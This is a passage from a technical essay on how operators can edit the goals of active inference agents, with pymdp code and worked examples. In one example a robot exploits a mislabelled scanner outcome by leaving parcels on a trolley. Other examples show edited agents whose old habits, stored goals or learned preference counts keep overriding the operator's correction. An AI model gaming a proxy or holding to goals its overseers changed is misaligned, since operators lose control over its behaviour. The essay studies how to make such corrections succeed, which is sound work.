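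The habit had affected the agent's behaviour even before the edit. In a similar simulation with habits disabled, the agent inferred after about 16 trials that the reward wasn't moving, and went straight to it. The agent with habits had learned to visit the cue first while it was unsure, and kept visiting it when there was nothing left to find out.

Schwöbel and colleagues studied how the length of training affects a habit, using an agent that chose between two levers. One lever paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. After training, they swapped the payout rates and measured how many trials the agent took to switch levers. Their rule has no precision parameter, so nothing amplifies the preferences relative to the habit. After 100 training trials or fewer, the agents switched within 20 trials. After 1,000 or more, agents with starting counts of 1 failed to switch during the 100-trial test.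 Those with starting counts of 10 failed after more than 5,000 training trials, and those with starting counts of 100 took only slightly longer to switch.

That experiment changed the environment but not the preferences, so some of the delay came from the time the agents needed to notice the swap. Friston and colleagues found a delay of four trials after a similar reversal in an agent with no habits. Schwöbel and colleagues then devalued the first lever's reward by lowering the agents' preference for it. Agents with starting counts of 50 or more changed levers immediately. Those with starting counts of 10 or less took up to four trials, and up to eight after at least 500 trials of training.

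These short delays may understate the problem for an operator, because the researchers devalued the reward and swapped the payouts at the same time. In their model, the agent learns a separate habit for each context, meaning each set of payout rules, and infers from surprising results that the context has changed. The swap therefore helped the agent abandon its old habit, which belonged to the old context. When an operator edits only C, the levers keep paying out as the agent expects, so it has little reason to infer a new context and the old habit stays in force. The agent might eventually infer one from its own choices, since the model also treats unexpected actions as evidence, but a strong habit makes such actions rare.

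Noise also makes habits harder to override. When the levers were completely reliable, all the agents changed their behaviour within ten trials. As the researchers made the levers less reliable, the delay grew until the agents failed to change within the test. Part of this delay again came from the difficulty of noticing the swap. The rest would also occur after an edit to C, because noisy outcomes reduce the new action's advantage, as in the last row of the table above.

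### Cached choices

Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, model a habit that C can't outweigh at any precision. Their agent stores the policy probabilities it has already calculated. In the simplest of their three schemes, it checks at the start of each trial whether a stored policy has a probability above 0.9. If so, it follows that policy without calculating any expected free energies. In the other two, it checks the store later, during planning or while evaluating policies.

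The schemes were tested in a double T-maze over 40 trials, with results averaged over 100 simulations. In the simplest scheme, the agent began to rely on stored policies at around trial 5. When the reward moved at trial 21, the agent kept going to the old location for a few trials, then lost confidence about where the reward was and started planning again.

Maisto and colleagues didn't simulate devaluation, and they state that their schemes work only while preferences stay fixed. After an edit to C, the reward would still appear where the agent expected it, so the agent would remain confident, the stored probability would stay above 0.9, and the program wouldn't read the new C. The maze withholds the reward 5% of the time, so a run of missing rewards might lower the agent's confidence enough to make it plan again, and the edit would then take effect by chance.

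An operator can fix this by clearing the store whenever C changes. No knowledge is lost, because the agent can recalculate everything that was in the store, but doing so takes some computing time. Saving that time is the purpose of the schemes, so an operator who edits C often would lose much of their benefit.

### Resetting E together with C

For a counted habit, the obvious remedy is to make E flat at the same time as editing C. In pymdp's JAX version, the operator can replace both in one step:

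```python
flat_E = jnp.where(agent.E > 0, 1.0, 0.0)
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C, x.E), agent, (new_C, flat_E))
```

(The ones don't need to add up to 1, because the softmax divides by the total.) In the left/right example, this removes the 2.20 nats that favoured left. At γ = 1, the agent now goes right with probability 0.83, the same as a planner with no habits, and passes the replanning test.

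The first line leaves any zeros in place because they may be deliberate. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent cannot select a policy with a prior of zero, whatever its score. Friston and colleagues use a zero count to turn off the habit in some of their simulations. A builder could forbid a dangerous policy in the same way, and a careless reset would lift the ban. If the program avoids the logarithm of zero by adding a tiny number, as Heins's tutorial did for preferences, the ban becomes a finite penalty of about 37 nats. At γ = 16, an edit that gave the forbidden policy an advantage of more than 2.3 nats would overcome it.

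If the agent learns its habits, the operator has to reset the counts as well. Otherwise the next update will calculate E from the old counts and bring the habit back. If the counts are reset to (1, 1) while the agent still has the old preferences, it can rebuild a troublesome habit in four trials.

Flattening E may not be enough to suppress the habit that Friston and colleagues modelled, because the habit keeps its learned transitions and F may still raise its probability. Setting its count to zero would turn it off completely. There is a rough parallel in animals. Schwöbel and colleagues cite experiments in which disabling the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, returned trained animals to goal-directed behaviour. They interpret this as flattening the habit prior, though they present the link between their model and the brain as speculative.

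A reset agent still falls short on the retraining test. If the left/right agent had preferred outcome 2 from the start, it would have formed a habit of going right. With counts of (1, 5), that habit would have raised the probability of going right from 0.83 to 0.96. So good habits make an agent more reliable when precision is low. In two illustrative runs by Schwöbel and colleagues, the agent with a strong habitual tendency chose the better lever in 94% of training trials, and the one with a weak tendency did so in 80%. The reset agent can form a new habit, but until it does, it will make more mistakes than a retrained agent.

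Flattening E also removes habits unrelated to the edit. Suppose the delivery robot's builders gave it the habit of charging at noon because it can't plan far enough ahead to predict a flat battery. An operator who flattens E to change where the robot delivers parcels will also remove the only thing that sends it back to the charger in time.

Keeping separate habits for each context would limit the damage. When Schwöbel and colleagues returned their agents to a familiar context, they settled on the right lever within three trials, compared with 40 to 45 the first time. Most of that gain came from remembering the levers' rewards, which a reset of E wouldn't erase, but the agents also recovered the habit that suited that context. An operator using this model could reset the habits in one context and keep the rest.

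pymdp has a single E for each agent, which applies in every state, so an operator can only be selective about policies. One way to do this is to make two trial copies with the new C, one with the old E and one with a flat E, and run `infer_policies` on both from a range of plausible beliefs. Wherever they favour different policies, a habit is overriding the new preferences. The operator can then lower the prior of the policies responsible and leave the others alone. But if the robot's policy for reaching the old delivery desk is also its policy for reaching the charger, no change to E will stop one habit and preserve the other.

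## Goals held outside the preference vector

An agent may still pursue its old goal after an operator correctly edits C and flattens E, because some explicit agents keep goals in other arrays or recalculate C from something else. The operator can print and change all of these arrays, but has to know that they exist.

### Intended states and inductive planning

C scores the agent's observations. pymdp also lets a builder mark the hidden states where the agent should end up, using an array called H that has a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for the rest. In a method called inductive planning, pymdp works out routes backwards from these states, which helps an agent whose goal lies beyond its planning horizon. An agent that plans one step ahead can't compare routes to a square four steps away, but it can follow a route that pymdp has already worked out.

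The function `generate_I_matrix` computes the route using H, the transitions B, a probability threshold and a depth. It ignores transitions with probabilities below the threshold. Starting from the marked states, it finds every state from which some action leads to one of them, then repeats the search from those states until it reaches the depth. The result, I, is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each number of backward steps.

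Take a corridor of five squares. The agent can step left or right, each step succeeds, and a step into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. If H marks square 1, I looks like this:

| Steps back from the goal | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
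| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is on square 3 and knows it. The first row with a 1 for square 3 is the row for two steps, so an agent heading for the goal should move next to a square with a 1 in the row for one step. Stepping right incurs a penalty because square 2 has a 1 in that row but square 4 doesn't.

The operator now wants the agent at the right-hand end and sets C to (0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2). Square 4 scores 1.6 more than square 2, the same advantage the edit gave to going right in the left/right example. Without H, the agent would step right with probability 0.83 at γ = 1. With H still marking square 1, the result depends on the penalty's size.

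A setting called `inductive_epsilon` controls the penalty, and its default is 0.001. The documentation describes it as tuning the strength of the inductive term but gives no formula. If the penalty were epsilon itself, a thousandth of a nat, inductive planning would hardly ever change a decision. It is more likely to be the natural logarithm of epsilon, in which case leaving the path costs 6.9 nats, over four times the new preference. Left then leads by 5.3 nats and the agent takes it with probability 0.995. It ends up on square 1, which has the lowest score in the edited C. (An operator can measure the penalty by scoring the policies twice from the same beliefs, with the `use_inductive` switch on and then off, and comparing the results.)

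Raising the precision γ doesn't help here, although it made a habit easier to overcome. The inductive term is part of the expected free energy, so γ multiplies it along with the preferences. At γ = 16, the lead for going left grows from 5.3 nats to 85.

Editing H isn't enough either, because the function that scores the policies takes I as an argument and never reads H. In a pymdp notebook that demonstrates the method, the code builds I once, then passes it to the policy update alongside C. If an operator moves the 1 in H from square 1 to square 5 and does nothing else, the agent still goes left, even though printing H shows the new goal. The notebook also picks H and C separately at random and never checks that they agree.

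A working edit therefore has to rebuild I:

```python
build_I = lambda H, B: control.generate_I_matrix(H, B, threshold, depth)
new_I = jax.vmap(build_I)(new_H, agent.B)
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C, x.H, x.I), agent, (new_C, new_H, new_I))
```

Here `threshold` and `depth` are the values the agent already uses, and `vmap` repeats the calculation for each agent on the batch axis. I also depends on B, so an agent that learns its transitions needs a new I from time to time anyway. If its program rebuilds I after each learning update, an edit to H that seemed to have failed will take effect after the next update.

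The depth can make a stale H hard to spot. The notebook uses a depth of 3. If the corridor's table I had only its first three rows, it would have no ones for squares 4 and 5, and so no route from either. An agent that started on square 5 would presumably follow C and stay there. An operator who tested the edit only from that end would think it had worked.

Turning inductive planning off removes the conflict, but you can't always move the goal into C instead. C has to give two squares the same score if they look identical to the agent, whereas H can mark only one of them.

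### Preferences the agent learns from its own history

Some agents learn C, so the operator's values may last only until the next update. pymdp doesn't learn C by itself. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) presents a mechanism called Pepper that does.

A Pepper agent first learns a world model from random behaviour. Its network weights then stay fixed while it goes through a series of episodes, and after each episode the program updates a set of counts:

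$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \alpha\, r_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the count for outcome i, $r_i$ records the agent's observations of that outcome during the episode, and α is the learning rate. Every count starts at 1. To evaluate plans, the program samples outcome probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by the counts and uses their logarithms as preferences. The agent therefore comes to prefer the outcomes it has seen most often, whether or not anyone intended this.

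A second version of the rule counts hidden states instead of outcomes. Sajid and colleagues store the resulting preferences under the letter D, which usually stands for the agent's initial beliefs, so an operator relying on the standard notation could easily miss them.

Pepper was tested in FrozenLake, a 16 by 16 grid of tiles, with the usual reward removed. On a fixed map, agents that learned preferences over states settled in one small area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored widely. When it changed at every step, they settled again, heading straight for one of two locations. Agents that learned preferences over tile types tended to favour the neutral tile, which covered most of the map.

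In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls. Those that started next to a wall stayed there. The network weights were frozen throughout, so Sajid and colleagues could attribute the changes in behaviour to the learned preferences.

The Pepper researchers didn't try to impose a new preference on a trained agent. In the closest experiment, they removed accumulated counts, and the agents went back to exploring. Clearing the counts seems to erase learned preferences, but it doesn't supply the ones an operator wants. The researchers also warn against using Pepper where people need control over the agent, as in autonomous vehicles, because it removes the designer's only clear way to set goals.

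To see what happens to an edit, suppose a simpler agent stores C and recalculates it from the counts after every ten-step episode, with a learning rate of 1. It has seen outcome 1 often and outcome 2 rarely, so its counts are (90, 10). The expected probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so C is (−0.11, −2.30). The operator swaps the two entries of C but doesn't change the counts.

| Moment | Counts | Lead of outcome 1 in C (nats) |
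|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (90, 10) | 2.20 |
| After the operator swaps C | (90, 10) | −2.20 |
| After an episode with only outcome 2 | (90, 20) | 1.50 |
| After an episode with only outcome 1 | (100, 20) | 1.61 |

During the first episode, the agent does what the operator asked. The update then restores the old preference, slightly weakened, and the agent starts to strengthen it again by returning to outcome 1. An operator who watched only the first episode would have no reason to suspect this. In Pepper, the edit might not last even one episode, because the program draws its preferences from the counts during the episode.

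The operator should also swap the counts, to (10, 90). Their total matters as much as their ratio. Counts of (1, 9) would produce the same C, but a single episode of outcome 1 would change them to (11, 9) and reverse the preference. With counts of (10, 90), the preference would last through seven such episodes.

Even this may not last. Suppose conditions change and the agent's best action now yields outcome 2 only 40% of the time. Every ten steps then add about six to the first count and four to the second. After 400 steps the counts are about (250, 250), and soon afterwards the agent prefers outcome 1 again. It now fails the replanning test it passed on the day of the edit, though nobody has edited it since. Setting the learning rate to zero would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer learn what people want, which was the attraction of learned preferences in Da Costa and colleagues'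 proposal.

### Preferences that depend on context

An agent may also have several sets of preferences and switch between them. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that has to decide whether to change lanes. (Albarracin and Friston also co-wrote the papers that argue for editable preferences.) A full line means the car should stay in its lane, and a dashed line means it may cross. A siren means it should make way for an emergency vehicle, even across a full line, although other drivers will then honk at it.

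The car's model has a hidden state for each of these legal contexts, the line and the emergency. C becomes a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each context. The car's preference for reaching the right-hand lane is mild in normal traffic and strong in an emergency. Its preference against honking is the same in every context.

Constant and colleagues ran seven combinations of line and emergency, each for ten decisions. With a full line and no emergency, the car drove up to the decision point and stayed in its lane. With an emergency, it crossed the full line despite the honking. It crossed a dashed line with or without an emergency. When the line changed from full to dashed partway through, the car waited for the change before crossing if there was no emergency, but crossed earlier if there was one.

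Suppose the right-hand lane has become a cycle track except where the line is dashed, and the operator wants the car to stop crossing full lines even for an ambulance. As illustrative scores, let the right-hand lane be worth 1 in normal traffic and 5 in an emergency, honking −3, and staying in lane 0. If the car is certain of the context and has nothing to find out, crossing scores as follows:

| Edit | Full line, normal | Dashed line, normal | Full line, emergency |
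|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2, stays | 1, crosses | 2, crosses |
| Right lane in normal traffic, 1 to −1 | −4, stays | −1, stays | 2, crosses |
| Right lane in an emergency, 5 to 1 | −2, stays | 1, crosses | −2, stays |
| Honking, −3 to −6 | −5, stays | 1, crosses | −1, stays |

In the second row, the operator edits the wrong column, so the car stops making lawful lane changes in normal traffic and still crosses the full line when it detects a siren. The third row shows the edit the operator needed.

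The fourth works too, but only because drivers in this model never honk for any other reason. For example, on a real road, a car with a stronger preference against being honked at might pull away too early at junctions.

Which column applies depends on the car's belief about the context. The car starts with an 87.5% probability that traffic is normal, and the siren signal is right 87.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one siren raises the probability of an emergency to only 50%, and a second raises it to 87.5%. If the program averages the scores over the two contexts, the right-hand lane is worth 3 after the first siren, which exactly cancels the honking, and 4.5 after the second. With the original scores, the car therefore has a reason to cross a full line only after the second siren.

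To predict what the car will do, an operator therefore has to read A and D as well as C. If D gave emergencies a probability of zero, the car would not infer an emergency from any siren and would never use the emergency column. Constant and colleagues similarly note that a car certain of one context would follow only that context's rules.

They set the car's preferences by hand and didn't change them during a run. They suggest that such a system could instead learn its scores from how often people do things, and so pick up local norms, such as whether pedestrians wait at a red light when no cars are coming. Such a car could derive every column of scores from counts, and an operator who changed only the emergency scores could lose the edit at the next update.

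### Preferences set by a higher level

In a two-level model, the upper level can choose a task and set the lower level's preferences to match. Suppose the delivery robot's upper level chooses between delivering and charging every 20 steps, and copies the values for that task from a stored table into the lower level's C. If an operator overwrites the lower C at step 7, the new behaviour lasts only 13 steps, because at step 20 the upper level chooses again and copies in values from the unedited table.

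If the robot delivers to the wrong floor, the table's entry for "deliver" is wrong, and the operator should change it. If the robot delivers when it should be charging, the table may be fine, and the operator has to change the upper level's preferences among tasks.

Correcting the table can leave the upper level with a false belief. Suppose the upper level's world model predicts that choosing "deliver" will put parcels on the ground-floor desk, but the table now sends the robot to the fourth floor. If the upper level still prefers to see parcels on the desk, it may keep choosing "deliver" and neglect charging because they never arrive there. The operator therefore has to correct the upper level's preferences and predictions too.

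### What a complete edit has to include

The safest order is to change whatever generates a value before changing the value itself. An omission may take a while to show.

| Where the goal is | What the operator must change | When an omission shows |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | The scores | At the next decision where they matter |
| H and I | H, then I rebuilt from H and B | When the agent is within the planner's depth of the old goal |
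| Preference counts | The counts, then C; perhaps the learning rate | After the next update |
| Context-dependent C | The column for each context the correction covers | When that context next occurs |
| A higher level | The table of preferences for each task, or the upper level's own preferences and predictions | At the next choice of task |

Habits need the separate reset of E and its counts.

The replanning test can check whether the edit is complete. The operator builds a second agent with the same A, B and D, the complete set of new preferences, a flat E and no preference learning, and gives it the edited agent's current beliefs. If the operator still wants a goal in H, the second agent needs that goal too, along with a newly built I. Wherever the two agents choose differently, the edited agent still has an old goal or habit.

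A single comparison right after the edit would miss most of the omissions in the table. The operator should repeat the comparison after a learning update and after the upper level has chosen a new task, and should run it in every context, simulating the siren if no real one occurs.

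## Learned world models that misdirect an edited preference

Suppose an operator has replaced every stored goal and reset the habits. The new C still affects behaviour only through the agent's world model, because C scores outcomes and the agent has to choose between actions. For a single action a taken in a known state s, the preference term is

$$U(a) = \sum_{o} C(o) \sum_{s'} A(o \mid s')\, B(s' \mid s, a)$$

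Here s′ is the next state and o is an outcome. If the agent learned A and B incorrectly from experience, a correct edit to its preferences can lead it toward the wrong outcomes.

### A correct edit and a false belief

A version of the left/right agent, edited to C = (0, 2), has a third possible outcome, a blank, which scores 0. Going right actually gives outcome 2 nine times in ten, but the agent's builders trained it while the machine on the right was out of order. The agent began with a count of 1 for each outcome on the right and then saw 17 blanks, so its counts are (1, 1, 18) and it believes that going right gives outcome 2 with probability 0.05. It has gone left thousands of times and correctly believes that going left gives outcome 2 with probability 0.10.

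$$U(\text{left}) = 0.10 \times 2 = 0.2 \qquad U(\text{right}) = 0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$$

Left leads by 0.1 nats, which pymdp's default γ of 16 scales to 1.6, so the agent chooses left with probability 0.83. With true beliefs, it would almost certainly have chosen right. As with a habit, watching the agent before the edit would not have revealed the problem, because left was the best way to get outcome 1 whether or not the machine on the right worked.

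Larger scores in C and a higher γ, the usual ways of overcoming a habit, make this worse because both multiply the advantage the agent wrongly gives to going left. With C = (0, 20), it is almost certain to go left. A lower γ helps if the agent samples its actions. At γ = 1 it goes right nearly half the time, and two good results there are enough to make it favor going right. If all the counts for the right-hand machine had been a hundred times larger, the agent would need about 125 visits.

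The scores from `infer_policies` help an operator tell a false belief from a habit. If a habit is the cause, right scores higher but the agent still goes left. If a false belief is the cause, left scores higher, but its score is only 0.2 when the operator knows that 1.8 is available. An operator who knows the truth can write it into A and also into the counts behind it, as with learned habits and preferences.

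This agent passes the replanning test, since a fresh planner with the same A and B would also go left. It may even pass the retraining test. An agent that had preferred outcome 2 from the start, seen the same 17 blanks and always taken its most probable action would still go left. Both tests compare the edited agent with another agent, and that agent can also be wrong.

### Places the agent never explored

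A new goal may lie somewhere the agent knows nothing about. In pymdp's tutorial on learning a grid world, agents start with a blank transition model, in which every move is equally likely to lead to any of the 49 squares. Suppose an agent knows most of a building but has a blank model of one nine-square room, and the operator edits C to favour an object in that room.

Once the agent is inside, all four moves have the same predicted results, so the preference term doesn't favour any of them. Raising γ doesn't help, because it multiplies a difference of zero. If the agent has a habit that makes going up twice as probable as any other move, it will favour going up even at γ = 16.

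If the agent has tried only some moves, information gain can determine which one it chooses. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) point out in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* that when observations reveal the state exactly, the expected information about the state equals the entropy of the agent's prediction. A move with a uniform prediction over nine squares therefore has an expected information gain of ln 9, or 2.2 nats, while a move with a certain result has none. The agent will try the unfamiliar move unless its preferences favour the familiar one by more than 2.2 nats.

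The term gives the same 2.2 nats to a move whose result is always random, so it only resembles curiosity about B. An agent with such a move available could keep choosing it and never explore the room.

### How old preferences shape what the agent learns

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, trained agents to cross a 3 by 3 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn where each move led. Each episode lasted five steps, including the starting one, so the agents had four moves. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

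The researchers gave the agents four types of preferences. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while soft ones spread it according to distance. Some agents had a separate preference for each step, which marked out a route, and the others had only the final goal. Step-by-step preferences could also be set in pymdp, using its table of preferences by planning step. Ten agents of each type trained for 200 episodes.

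| Preferences | How often the agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, stepwise | All ten in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, stepwise | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after episode 17 |
| Soft, final goal only | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, final goal only | A smaller drop, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |

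Torresan and colleagues also report that agents with only a final goal reached it 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures appear to be the share of time steps spent at the goal rather than the share of successful episodes, because the paper links them to maps of how often the agents occupied each square. An agent that needs four moves can be at the goal only on the last of the five steps, so the highest possible figure is 20%. If so, the agents succeeded in about 75% of episodes with soft preferences and 71% with hard ones.

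Agents with stepwise goals were the most successful, but they settled on one route and repeated it. Agents with only a final goal eventually found all six routes and learned more of the grid's transitions. The grid has 36 combinations of a square and a move, and an agent that repeats one four-move route gets direct evidence about only four of them.

Torresan and colleagues didn't change any goals midway, so we can only infer what an edit would do. If an operator moved the goal to the bottom-left corner, the agents with hard, stepwise goals would probably have a poor model of the routes there, while agents that had done worse on the old goal would start with a better model. The researchers suggest something similar about blocked paths, but they didn't test that either.

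They did find that a partly learned model can distort the scores. In agents with only a final goal, some unfamiliar plans that missed the goal scored better than familiar plans that reached it. Their version of expected free energy, where lower is better, includes a risk term that measures how far the predicted states diverge from the preferred ones. Suppose the preferences give the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each other square 0.01. A step that the agent knows will end on a wrong square has a risk of 4.6 nats, a step onto the goal 0.08, and a step with a blank prediction 1.9. A familiar route that crosses three other squares before reaching the goal totals 13.9, while four blank predictions total only 7.6.

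These agents still usually reached the goal because they summed the probabilities of all plans that began with the same action. Torresan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to episodes in which the unfamiliar plans outweighed the others. After an edit, an agent might therefore abandon a familiar route to the new goal and try an unfamiliar one.

Tschantz and colleagues found that what an agent learns depends on its preferences. They simulated a bacterium that could run forwards or tumble into a random new direction, and that preferred to face up a chemical gradient. Agents that acted on this preference learned mostly about running up the gradient. New agents with the opposite preference learned mostly about running down the gradient. Agents that acted at random or purely from curiosity learned the same model under either preference. These results suggest that an agent whose preference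 was reversed after learning to act on it would probably know little about running in its newly preferred direction. The experiment did not test how such an agent would behave, because each agent kept one preference throughout.

Some agents also failed to learn what their goals required. After 4,000 steps, 36% of those that pursued the preference without any curiosity had a model that couldn't get them up the gradient, and 10,000 steps made no difference. Examining one of these agents showed that it believed tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing the right way, so it tumbled constantly and never collected the evidence against that belief. An edited agent could behave like this one and still pass the retraining test.

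*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) compares agents trained on a task with agents that wandered first and received their goal later. In another 3 by 3 grid, both groups moved at random in a test of how many steps they could predict before making a mistake. The middle half of the wandering agents predicted 36 to 40 steps, compared with 25 to 39 for the task-trained agents. In a simpler task with a lever, most agents learned the same model either way. The researchers predict that training on a less informative target would leave agents less able to adapt to other goals.

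### Experiments that change the goal after learning

The wandering agents' case comes fairly close to an edit, because they went from having no goal in the environment to having one. They could work out a new policy from their existing model in a single update, without further experience. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), an agent that moves balls around also explored first, until it had found all the allowed transitions. It then received preferences and could plan how to rearrange the balls. The bacteria that Tschantz and colleagues trained on random actions or curiosity alone could also climb the gradient, at least to some extent, when the researchers let them act on the preference.

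A new goal can therefore take effect quickly in an agent with a broad model. None of these agents had first learned under a competing preference, so the experiments don't measure how much a narrow model would slow down an edit. (Researchers have tested neural agents more directly, by changing their rewards after training.)

In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) swapped the positions of a goal and a hole after their agent had learned where they were. The agent recovered after a single episode, but its model already included both arrangements, so it only had to infer which one applied. The swap changed the environment rather than the agent's preferences. A preference edit might work as quickly if the agent's model already covered the new goal.

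### When the agent pursues the label

C identifies outcomes by their position in a list, and operators rely on the names that somebody gave those positions. Suppose the delivery robot's "delivered" outcome is a reading from a scanner beside the desk, and the scanner also responds to parcels on a trolley next to it. This did no harm while the robot's preferences were mainly about its battery. When the operator raises the score of "delivered", the robot starts leaving parcels on the trolley, which is one move closer than the desk.

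The robot's experience won't correct this, because its A accurately predicts the reading it gets from the trolley. The robot also passes both tests, since a fresh planner or a retrained robot would use the trolley too. The operator needs to score a different outcome, such as the recipient's signature, or use H to mark the hidden state in which the parcel is on the desk.

If A is wrong as a prediction, the agent can at least find out. Suppose decorators had hung the fourth-floor sign on the third floor while the robot was learning. After an edit that favours the sign, the robot goes to the third floor, doesn't see it, and has evidence against its A. In *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024), researchers changed what an agent would observe in one of 16 industries. Its score fell steeply, then rose steadily over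 20 trials without reaching its former maximum. After a broader change, the agent passed its old maximum by the 18th trial. Its goal stayed the same in both cases, so it still had reason to collect the relevant evidence.

Marking a hidden state in H works only if the operator knows what that state stands for. When an agent learns A and B together, the numbering of its states can be arbitrary. According to pymdp's tutorial, such learning shouldn't be expected to work in general if both start out blank. The FEPS agents had several internal states for each observation and had to settle on which one stood for which place. Two agents trained in the same grid could match states to places differently, so an H written for one might send the other to the wrong square.

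An agent's states may also leave out a distinction that the new goal needs. *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reinforcement learning method that groups observations by their relevance to reward and treats everything else as noise. An active inference agent with states grouped in this way might put red and blue parcels in the same state. It would then predict the same mix of colours under every policy, so no score for red parcels could change its choice. The paper's method can add states as it learns, but overwriting C doesn't add any.

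### Whether curiosity repairs the model

Active inference agents seek information, so they might repair their own models after an edit. To do this reliably, they need the parameter information term for A and B, which pymdp turns off by default.

Tschantz and colleagues took one of the bacteria that tumbled constantly and turned this kind of curiosity on. It kept tumbling for about 900 steps. Each tumble left it less to learn about tumbling, until the information it expected from running outweighed the supposed advantage of tumbling. It then ran, found that running worked, and kept running whenever it faced up the gradient.

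The repair worked because the value of what the agent could still learn about running exceeded the gap in preference. In the left/right example, the gap is larger. With counts of (1, 1, 18), one more visit to the right is worth 0.042 nats of information about A, and another visit to the left is worth almost nothing, but left leads by 0.1 nats. Turning the term on lowers the probability of left from 0.83 to 0.72, so an agent that takes the most probable action still goes left every time. Waiting doesn't help, because the agent gets no new evidence about the right and can learn almost nothing more about the left.

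A smaller edit would work better. With C = (0, 0.5), left leads by only 0.025 nats, so the agent goes right to find out what is there. The operator can raise the score after the agent has learned that the machine works.

The operator could also make the agent less certain of what it has learned:

```python
softer_pA = [a / 4 for a in agent.pA]
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C, x.pA), agent, (new_C, softer_pA))
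```

`pA` holds the counts from which the agent computes A. Dividing them all by four leaves the agent's predictions unchanged but raises the value of a visit to the right to 0.12 nats, enough to outweigh the left's advantage. The agent also becomes less certain of what it had learned correctly, and may spend time checking it again.

Without such a step, experience makes an agent harder to correct. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that an agent that keeps adding counts grows more confident in its A, which is fine only while its environment stays much the same. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) mentions gradual forgetting as a way to keep such agents flexible.

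Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that a sufficiently curious agent will learn the truth under certain conditions. The agent's initial uncertainty must be finite, and the actions it tries must give results that distinguish the true hypothesis from the false ones. The weight β that it gives to information must also satisfy

$$\beta \ge \min_x \frac{\mathbb{E}[h(x)]}{I(x)}$$

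where h(x) is the cost of the result of action x under the agent's preferences, and I(x) is the information it expects to gain. The expected probability of the false hypotheses then falls to ε or less within

$$T = \frac{\beta_{\max} H_0}{\delta\, \varepsilon}$$

steps, where $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest weight used, $H_0$ is the agent's initial uncertainty, and δ measures how well its least revealing action separates the hypotheses.

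For the left/right agent, suppose outcome 2 has a penalty of 0 and every other outcome has a penalty of 2. Going right then has an expected penalty of 1.9 and yields 0.042 nats of information, so the condition requires a weight of about 45 on information gain. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes a discrete set of hypotheses. A weight of about 2.4 would be enough to send this agent right, but the usual expected free energy fixes the weight at 1. Larger scores in C raise the required weight, because they increase the penalties without increasing the information. The proof also covers only agents that choose one action at a time, which excludes an agent that has to plan ten moves to reach the place it needs to learn about.

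Until the agent has repaired its model, it either acts on its false beliefs or experiments. Nine hundred steps take a minute and a half at ten decisions a second, but a robot that makes one decision per delivery could misplace 900 parcels. Experimenting is particularly risky when the edit is meant to prevent an outcome. If an operator gives the robot a strong dislike of spills but the robot doesn't know which actions cause them, it may have to spill things to learn which actions to avoid.

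Builders can reduce this risk by letting the agent explore before deployment, preferably in a simulation. pymdp's tutorial does this for 40 blocks of 50 steps, with a flat C, the preference term switched off and the parameter information term switched on. Broad exploration takes longer than training on one task. In the FEPS grid, agents that explored first needed about 28,000 episodes before they could predict 65 steps in a row, compared with 17,500 for agents trained on the task. Builders would have to spend that extra time on every agent, including those whose preferences nobody edits.

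## Where deep agents keep their preferences

C can be a list of scores when an agent distinguishes only a few outcomes. But a camera that takes 64-by-64-pixel colour pictures can produce so many different images that their number has nearly 30,000 digits, so C can't list a score for each one.

Agents that work with images use neural networks instead of the tables. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers that summarises the agent's situation. A decoder replaces A and turns a latent state back into a predicted image. A transition network replaces B and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

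None of these networks has an obvious place for C. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review of deep agents, groups the ways of specifying preferences into preferences over observations, preferences over internal states, rewards and learned preferences. It calls defining an artificial agent's preferences an unresolved problem in many practical applications. The designer's choice among these options determines what an operator has to edit later and whether the operator can interpret it.

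### Rewards as preferences

Many designers borrow a reward function from reinforcement learning, where the environment gives the agent a number after each action. Beren Millidge's *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019) describes this as encoding the reward directly in the priors. If the reward is treated as a log preference, rewards of 2 and 0 have the same effect as C = (2, 0).

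In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built an agent of this kind, which plans with the help of a habit network. In one task, it sees a single shape, moves it around, and earns a reward when the shape crosses the bottom of the picture. Squares belong in the bottom-left corner, and hearts and ellipses in the bottom-right.

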